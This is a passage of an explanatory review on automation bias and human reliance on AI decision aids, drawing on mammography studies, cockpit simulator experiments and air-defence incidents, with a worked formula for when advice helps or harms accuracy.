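# AI decision aids, human misreading of evidence, and automation bias

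## The question, the terms and how errors are counted

A decision aid is software that analyses evidence and offers a finding, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Radiologists use decision aids to look for tumours, pilots to recognise engine faults, and judges to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Doctors can now give a patient's file to a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The usual justification for decision aids is that people should decide better when they see both the evidence and the software's answer than when they see only the evidence. Whether they do depends on which cases the person and the software each get wrong, and on what people do when the software's answer differs from their own.

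When a woman with breast cancer has a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the radiologist may miss a tumour that detection software marks, the software may miss one that the radiologist sees, or both may miss it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, counted how often each of these happens. They ran a commercial detection program on the mammograms of 454 women at Seoul National University Hospital who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other, and compared the output with the reports that radiologists had written at the time. The radiologists and the program both found 205 of the cancers. The program alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found the other 145. Some of those 145 were probably impossible for any reader to find on a mammogram, because the count includes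 tumours that showed up only on other examinations such as ultrasound or MRI.

The radiologists' reports served as the unaided reading, a person's judgement of the evidence made without seeing the machine's output. The radiologists' sensitivity, the share of true cases that a reader catches, was 53.5%, against 59.7% for the program. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a reader correctly clears. The program's specificity was 93.8% on 454 matched women with no recurrence. It raised 28 false alarms, and the radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative.

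### Three comparisons

The Seoul figures show whether radiologists or the program missed fewer cancers when each worked alone. No radiologist in the study looked at the program's marks, so the figures don't show whether doing so would help a radiologist find more cancers than before, or do better than the program by itself. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

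The distinction matters in practice, as one experiment they discuss shows. It tested different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was 73% accurate on each task. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with advice, a large gain but still four points below the machine alone. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either the people or the machine alone.

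An institution that must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons may care only about augmentation, which means that the person does better with the AI than alone. An institution that is free to choose needs to know whether the pair outperforms the better of the person and the AI working alone. On average, the pairs in this literature outperform the person alone but do not outperform the better of the two. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same result in newer experiments with generative AI.

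### The four possible cases

Any case with a known answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the person alone and the machine alone get it right.

| Person alone | Machine alone | Cancers in Jung and colleagues | What advice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 205 | Support a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | 66 | Correct the person (positive consultation) |
| Right | Wrong | 38 | Mislead the person (negative consultation) |
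| Wrong | Wrong | 145 | Strengthen a wrong answer (false confirmation) |

A consultation is positive when advice changes a person's wrong answer to a right one, and negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Under-reliance occurs when a person rejects or discounts correct advice and keeps a wrong answer. Some researchers call this algorithm aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, so a person can fall short by following too much advice or too little.

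False confirmation occurs when wrong advice agrees with a person's wrong answer and makes them more confident in it. Accuracy does not change, but a more confident doctor may cancel the follow-up test that would have exposed the mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a mechanism that could produce this. People may treat the machine's opinion as independent of their own even though both rest partly on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. In the model, the harm from double counting can outweigh the benefit of the machine's extra information. When the overlap in information is moderate, a weak machine's advice makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold the advice until the machine improves. This result is theoretical and does not establish how large the effect is in real clinics.

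When a person and a machine err on different cases, their errors are complementary, since each could correct the other. The Seoul data include 104 complementary errors. They also include 145 cancers that both missed, far more than the roughly 85 expected if the two sets of errors had been independent. Part of the reason is that some tumours are hard for everyone. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports a median human error rate of 62.6% on the 13 malignant lesions that the AI failed to locate. But *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found a difference in size among 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The median was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the people missed.

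Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence, even when the evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes machine cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers first separated two kinds of automation bias error in cockpit experiments. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as operating on a harmless shadow that the software marked. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

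Commission errors and negative consultations overlap but are not the same, because someone who acts on wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) therefore measure automation bias by negative consultations alone, which requires knowing that the person was right before seeing the advice.

### Calculating the net effect

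On a yes-or-no question, advice can change accuracy only where person and machine disagree, provided that people do not abandon an answer the machine shares. Let W be the share of all cases in which only the person is wrong, and R the share in which only the machine is wrong. Let r(+) be the rate at which people switch to the machine's answer in the W cases, where switching helps, and r(−) the rate at which they switch in the R cases, where it hurts. Then:

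change in accuracy = W × r(+) − R × r(−)

Advice does net harm when r(−)/r(+) exceeds W/R. W minus R equals the machine's accuracy minus the person's, so W/R is above 1 whenever the machine is more accurate. A person advised by a more accurate machine therefore loses accuracy only if they follow its wrong advice more readily than its right advice, by a factor greater than W/R. If the machine is less accurate than the person, the person has to follow its right advice more readily than its wrong advice just to break even.

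People who use the machine's advice are more accurate than the machine alone only if the right answers they keep despite wrong advice, R × (1 − r(−)), outnumber the corrections they refuse, W × (1 − r(+)).

In an example with 1,000 cases, a person is right in 80% and a machine in 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 20 cases (a tenth of the person's 200 errors). Only the person is wrong in 180 cases (W), and only the machine is wrong in 80 (R). If the person accepts half of the useful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones, they gain 90 correct cases, lose 24 and finish at 86.6%, which is 6.6 points above the person alone and 3.4 points below the machine. The middle column of figures keeps both accuracies but raises the number of shared errors to 80. In the last column, the errors are independent again, but the person is right in 90% of cases and the machine in 80%.

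| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | 80 shared errors | Accuracies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone, person / machine | 800 / 900 | 800 / 900 | 900 / 800 |
| Both right | 720 | 780 | 720 |
| Only the person wrong (W) | 180 | 120 | 80 |
| Only the machine wrong (R) | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Gained at r(+) = 50% | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Lost at r(−) = 30% | 24 | 6 | 54 |
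| Right with advice | 866 | 854 | 886 |
| Best possible | 980 | 920 | 980 |
| W/R | 2.25 | 6 | 0.44 |

The best possible result is the score of someone who picks the right answer whenever either party has it. When the two parties share 80 errors, that score falls from 98% to 92%, and the result at the same switching rates falls from 86.6% to 85.4%, although neither party has become less accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that, in general, accuracy alone does not guarantee that a pair can gain, and that the correlation between their errors plays a large part. In the swapped column, the same switching rates lower the person's score by 1.4 points, because their ratio, 0.6, is now above W/R.

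Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give real values for all four cases. They compared a language model's answers to 3,957 questions about AI behaviour and factual accuracy with the most common answer from three human raters. The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. The people alone were wrong on 15.5% and the model alone on 12.7%, so the best possible result from choosing between their answers was 78.0%, about 13 points above the model. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

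Other raters answered the same questions after seeing up to three candidate answers from the model, and scored 61.7%, almost the same as raters who had not seen them. With the model's answers, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not identify the causal effect of the assistance. Still, the results show that overall accuracy can barely change while people catch far fewer of a model's mistakes.

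Other papers use measures equivalent to the two switching rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) calls r(+) "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − r(−) "relative self-reliance". *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, and for a "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people switched to the machine's answer. The switch fraction on its own is of little use here because it counts good and bad switches together.

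An interface can make people follow both right and wrong advice more often without making them better at telling the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) ran an experiment comparing several ways of presenting advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Between two of these, the rate at which participants followed right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

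### What the formula misses

Researchers can calculate a switching rate only if they know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes access to that earlier judgement. Often in practice there is no such judgement, because the marks are already on the screen when the radiologist opens the image. A radiologist who glances at an unmarked image and moves on may have made an omission error without changing an earlier judgement.

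Detecting such errors requires a comparison group that works without the aid. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used one and found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. If the study had instead recorded a first opinion, participants would have looked for the error before the lack of an alert could reassure them, and the study could easily have missed most of this increase.

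The formula also assumes two possible answers. A doctor choosing among a dozen diagnoses may be wrong in a different way from the machine, and after seeing its suggestion may settle on a diagnosis that neither had proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts this last possibility among the benefits of collaboration. The formula also gives every error the same weight, though few hospitals would weight a missed cancer the same as a false alarm. Running the calculation separately for people with and without the disease addresses this.

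A more common source of confusion is the reader study, an experiment in which professionals judge a fixed set of cases whose true answers are known. Researchers often plant wrong advice in the set because a system that rarely errs would otherwise produce too few errors to study. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, which he judges to be far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. He also describes a trial with doctors in which three of six patient vignettes contained deliberate errors. A fall in accuracy on such cases is evidence that people follow bad advice, but it can't be used to estimate the net effect until the machine's real error rate is known.

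In the worked example, whether the aid appears to help depends on how often its advice is wrong. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the person alone is right in 80 of the 100 cases where the machine errs, but the advised person is right in only 56, a fall of 24 points. In the 900 cases where the machine is right, advice raises accuracy by 10 points, from 80% to 90%. At the machine's real error rate of 10%, the net result is the gain of 6.6 points already calculated. If the same people switched at the same rates on a test set where 30% of the advice was wrong, advice would add 7 points to overall accuracy and subtract 7.2, so the aid would look slightly harmful. The gain and loss are equal at an error rate of about 29%.

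The real error rate is hard to find because it depends on the kind of error and on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies covering 447,676 screening mammograms, pooled results for Transpara, a program that scores each examination. Raising the score needed for an alarm from 3 to 9 cut the false positive proportion from 71.83% to 10.77% and raised the false negative proportion from 0.02% to 0.12%. r(−) may also change when errors become rare. A radiologist who has just seen the software fail on several images in a short session has much more reason to be wary of the next mark than one who has seen no failure for months.

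## Pilots and air-defence crews

Long before hospitals had software that marked tumours, airliners had computers that monitored the instruments and told the crew what to do. Psychologists who studied those cockpits were among the first to measure omission and commission errors. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for an experiment of the same design.

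### Students with an imperfect monitor

Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, for 100 events in all. For half of the students, an on-screen decision aid announced these events and recommended a response.

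The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no message on six of them and, on the other six, recommended something that the map or the gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right. The students could check any message by looking at another part of the screen.

On the six events where the aid stayed silent, students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%, while students with it missed 2.44, or 41%. The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65% of the time. Only one student never followed it, and 23% followed it all six times.

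Even so, the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 11.83 | 5.64 | −6.19 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the top and bottom rows, and the row for the 12 failures is the difference between them. Students with the aid did better than people without it, but they were right on 88.67 events, hardly more than the 88 the aid got right alone.

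The aided students could have done much better. The unaided students were almost perfect on the 12 events where the aid failed, so the aid and the unaided students rarely erred on the same events. Someone who always sided with whichever was right would have scored nearly 100. In the formula for net effect, W is about 16 events and R about 12. The aided students recovered 69% of the W events and lost 52% of the R events. Different students worked with and without the aid, so these percentages reflect differences between groups, not individual changes of mind. The scoring may also explain part of the unaided students' near-perfect record, because Skitka counted any button press on the silent events, even a wrong one, as noticing.

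The experimenters set the aid's error rate at 12%, and the overall gain depends on that rate. Advice raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where the aid was right and lowered it by about 52 points where the aid failed. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about a fifth of events.

The students followed the aid even though they thought it less reliable than it was. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its advice was wrong made fewer omission and commission errors. (Skitka's text presents the correlations as evidence that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the questionnaire asked students to estimate the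 aid's failures, and the correlations are negative.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

Skitka's second experiment tested ways to reduce these errors. It used the same simulator with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. Some crews had the usual instruction that they could check the aid's advice against the gauges. Others were told they must check it, and a third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and why people make them. For half of the crews, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

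Neither a second person nor the word on the screen made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must check the advice did not significantly reduce commission errors. Teaching them about the two kinds of error significantly reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with the usual instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. One possible reason is that wrong advice gives a trained person something specific to check, whereas nothing prompts a check when the aid gives no alert. The trained students still followed over 40% of the wrong advice.

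### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Students have little at stake in a simulator and no training as pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. In one event, the aircraft's computer gave a false warning of an engine fire, which the other engine instruments did not support.

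When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been present. A pilot who acts on a fire warning and later wrongly recalls other signs of fire will honestly report having checked. Interviews are therefore a risky way to judge whether people verify a machine's advice, as are crews' memories in accident investigations.

The false memories also make commission errors harder to explain. Skitka distinguishes between people acting before they look at the other instruments and people looking but discounting what they see. A false memory fits either explanation. The pilot may never have looked and later remembered signs that usually accompany a fire warning, or may have looked while expecting a fire and misread a normal gauge.

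Mosier and colleagues also made pilots accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change how they performed. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This pattern comes from an analysis run after the experiment, so it may mean only that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. It does match the student results, in which those who handed responsibility to the aid made more errors.

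### An explanation based on attention

Researchers had long studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of experiments and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

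In their account, an operator with too much to watch pays less attention to whatever the machine is handling. Because the machine is usually right, this usually does no harm, and the operator learns to look even less. When the machine then misses a fault, the operator isn't watching the gauge that would have revealed it and makes an omission error. When the machine gives wrong advice, the operator follows it without checking and makes a commission error.

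An operator may also look at the right gauge but pay too little attention to notice that it contradicts the machine. Eye-tracking can record where someone looks, and studies of radiologists have used it to measure reduced search, but it cannot by itself show what the person took in.

Skitka's first experiment fits this account in part. The joystick task competed continuously with the gauges for attention, and students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. But their tracking was not significantly better, as it should have been if the aid had freed attention for the joystick, and they did not find the work easier. They seem to have watched the gauges less without putting the spare attention to any measurable use.

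Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts and novices are both susceptible to automation bias, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's second experiment supports the conclusion about training for omission errors, but only partly for commission errors, which fell by about a third when students learned about them specifically.

### Three air-defence incidents

Air-defence crews work in the conditions where the attention account predicts trouble. They watch many tracks at once, have minutes or less to decide, and see most of the evidence through the same system that interprets it. Discussions of human reliance on machines often cite three air-defence incidents, although people relied on the machine in only one of them.

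On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed a launch. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on the satellites' sensors as the flare of rocket engines. The Soviet government published no inquiry, so the story rests largely on what Petrov told interviewers years later.

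Petrov compared the machine's report with other information, which most of Skitka's students failed to do. He relied partly on an assumption that a nuclear war would begin with a large attack. If the United States had launched a small first strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a correct warning.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which examined the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor from take-off until the missiles hit. Its transponder was sending a type of code that airliners use.

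The crew had identified Flight 655 as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military transponder code, which he may have picked up from another aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left. Others then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His large display screens did not show altitude, so he relied heavily on what the crew read out. Fogarty's inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted later information to fit that expectation.

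According to the inquiry, Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder code correctly, but the crew misread or misreported the data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. A person could have worked out from the data that the aircraft was an airliner, but the inquiry does not describe the system identifying it as one and the crew overruling it. The crew's error did as much harm as rejecting good advice would have done. Showing altitude on the captain's screen might have prevented it, but a remedy aimed at distrust of machines probably would not have.

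The third case involves two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

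The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The aircraft's flight path matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the inquiry judged those criteria too broad. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone else.

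In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the 2003 accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the decision aid, and add that established practice favoured the automated settings. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, likewise found that crews had learned to trust the software. Relying on automation suits a battery facing a barrage of missiles, when hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so even a very low rate of misclassification could present crews with more friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles than real missiles.

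| Incident | What the instruments showed | What the people believed | Who misread the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Satellite reports of five launches, with no confirmation from ground radar | That the alarm was false | The satellite system |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a transponder code of a type used by airliners | That a fighter was descending to attack | The crew |
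| Patriot batteries, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile in one case and a ballistic missile in the other | That they faced a missile attack | The software first, and the crews did not correct it |

The Patriot accidents come closest to automation bias, but they fit the definition imperfectly, because the battery that shot down the Tornado had little evidence to check and little time to check it. Kahn and colleagues attribute the fault to the organisation, not to an operator's bias, when its procedures tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Narrower classification criteria and a working link to other units would have helped that crew more than being told to be more sceptical.

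These incidents cannot show how often crews trust machines too much or too little, because people remember them for ending in disaster or coming close to it. Nobody has counted the occasions when an operator rightly believed an alarm, or dismissed one and was lucky. A single case also does not show what would have happened under a different rule. A general policy of distrusting the machine would have suited Petrov, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust its data. Choosing between the two policies requires error rates, and to measure those, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong.

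### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an online experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants compared the wings and tail of an aircraft in a picture with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures, with 10 seconds for each of the first five and 7 seconds for each of the last five, which were harder. After each first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer.

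The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described each source as either having undergone extensive testing and training or still undergoing it, and they decided at random whether the recommendation was right. In a ninth of the rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

With advice, people changed their answer 23% of the time. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so it understates how often they switched when the advice disagreed with them. Random advice on a two-way question contradicts about half of all first answers, so people may have switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

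Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index, and estimated how often people at each level would switch after advice from an algorithm. Their main finding is that the estimate rose from 20% for people with the lowest scores to 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this pattern as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and a better balance among those who know a lot.

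However, like the switch fraction, the curve counts good and bad switches together, so its peak may not indicate automation bias. A supplementary analysis that separates them found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. This is some evidence that people with more background were better at telling right advice from wrong.

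Many participants also had trouble with the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right went on to change their answer after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer, so following a supposedly tested algorithm may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

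Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because the harder rounds hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could check the answer properly.

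The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages are shares of all the rounds in the analysis, including those in which the advice was right. The paper's statistical model includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. In that model, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' rate is still about half the public's, but the chance that a wrong recommendation changes someone's answer is roughly double the headline figure for each group.

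Both groups appeared to reject right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. They say they analysed only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easier rounds with advice from an algorithm. Excluding the rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant should have cut these totals roughly in half.

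If the agreements remained in the data, someone who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. This could account for most of the reported rejections. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and were counted as rejecting it in 229. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, the advice would have agreed with them in about 200 of those rounds. The estimate is rough, but it makes the comparison between aversion and automation bias unreliable.

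The algorithm's advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which made it worthless on a question with two possible answers. A participant who knew this would have done best to ignore the advice, and the researchers would then have recorded every refused correction as algorithm aversion. Participants had only a description of the algorithm's testing to judge it by, so they could not have known. The cadets responded to that description, switching their answers more often for a well-tested adviser than for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between the two.

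Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain why fewer cadets followed wrong advice, though they say their study cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets did far better on the practice task, getting 77% right against 52%, and took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background but cannot separate the effect of training from that of the year, the country or the kind of person who chooses a military academy.

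The cadets' result also covers only commission errors, because participants always answered before seeing any advice and could not revise their answer when no advice came. In Skitka's second experiment, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

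## Radiologists reading mammograms

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram every year or two. A radiologist checks four X-ray images, usually two of each breast, for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report error rates from MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with the country's usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The usual practice caught 73.8% of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, it found about five cancers, missed nearly two that appeared after a clear result and before the next screening was due (called interval cancers), and recalled about 15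 women who had no cancer.

A false recall leads to further imaging, sometimes a biopsy, and an anxious wait. Because almost every woman screened is healthy, a drop in specificity of one percentage point causes about ten more false recalls per 1,000 women screened, twice the number of cancers that screening finds.

Missed cancers affect fewer women but can do each of them much more harm. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 43-year-old whose 2015 mammogram showed specks of calcium that the radiologist judged benign. Five years later, another radiologist noticed that the specks had multiplied and looked suspicious. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts, and the woman had her breast removed. The case illustrates how an earlier report, like advice from software, can influence a later reading and discourage a fresh look.

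According to *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024), AI programs working alone compare well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems used in Australia, Sweden and the UK. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that in a study of more than 30,000 examinations at the University of California, Los Angeles, a commercial program's negative results were about as reliable as the radiologists', but it raised more false alarms than they did.

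### Computer-aided detection before deep learning

Radiologists had a long and mostly disappointing experience with an earlier generation of this software, called computer-aided detection (CAD). It marked places on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided which marks mattered. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

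In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. The program marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those 31, but most of its marks were false alarms, and it marked 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer whom they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

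In 1,000 women of whom seven have cancer, those changes would result in less than one extra cancer detected and about 70 more false recalls. The test cases were unusually hard, so the figures for ordinary screening would differ. But because cancer is rare in screening, the trade-off is much worse there than in the test set, where a quarter of the women have cancer and the changes look reasonable.

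Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, studied how readers perform when the program leaves a cancer unmarked. They gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with CAD output selected to be wrong on an unusually large share of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without CAD. On average, the readers with CAD caught fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. Skitka found the same pattern of omission errors in students whose cockpit aid gave no alert.

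An average over all readers can hide such losses. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 fairly easy cancers, most of which the program had marked. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers. The second estimate is imprecise because it rests on six people, but it is plausible. Skilled readers find the easy cancers anyway, so the marks help them little, and the absence of a mark can lead them to dismiss a difficult cancer that a weaker reader would never have noticed.

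Large studies of ordinary practice then failed to find the expected benefit. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American screening centres between 1998 and 2002, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while sensitivity did not improve statistically significantly. A 2011 study again found more recalls with no gain in sensitivity, and invasive tumours were no smaller or less advanced with CAD.

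Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with or without computer-aided detection (CAD) between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Clinics chose whether to use CAD, so other differences between them could have affected the results. But the 107 radiologists in the study who had worked both ways caught fewer cancers when they used CAD.

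Accounts of this failure usually blame the technology. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues argue that researchers may have paid too little attention to how people responded to the marks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Newer programs use deep learning, in which software learns what cancer looks like from large numbers of labelled images. A researcher who studied cancers missed by these programs told the Radiological Society of North America that they produce far fewer false positives than the older ones. This reduces the problem that Fenton measured but may worsen the one that Alberdi measured, because people have more reason to trust a program that is usually right when it marks nothing.

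### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much radiologists' accuracy depends on whether an AI's advice is right. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious and guides what happens next. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It got 12 of the other 40 wrong. Other researchers later used this design to test AI agents.

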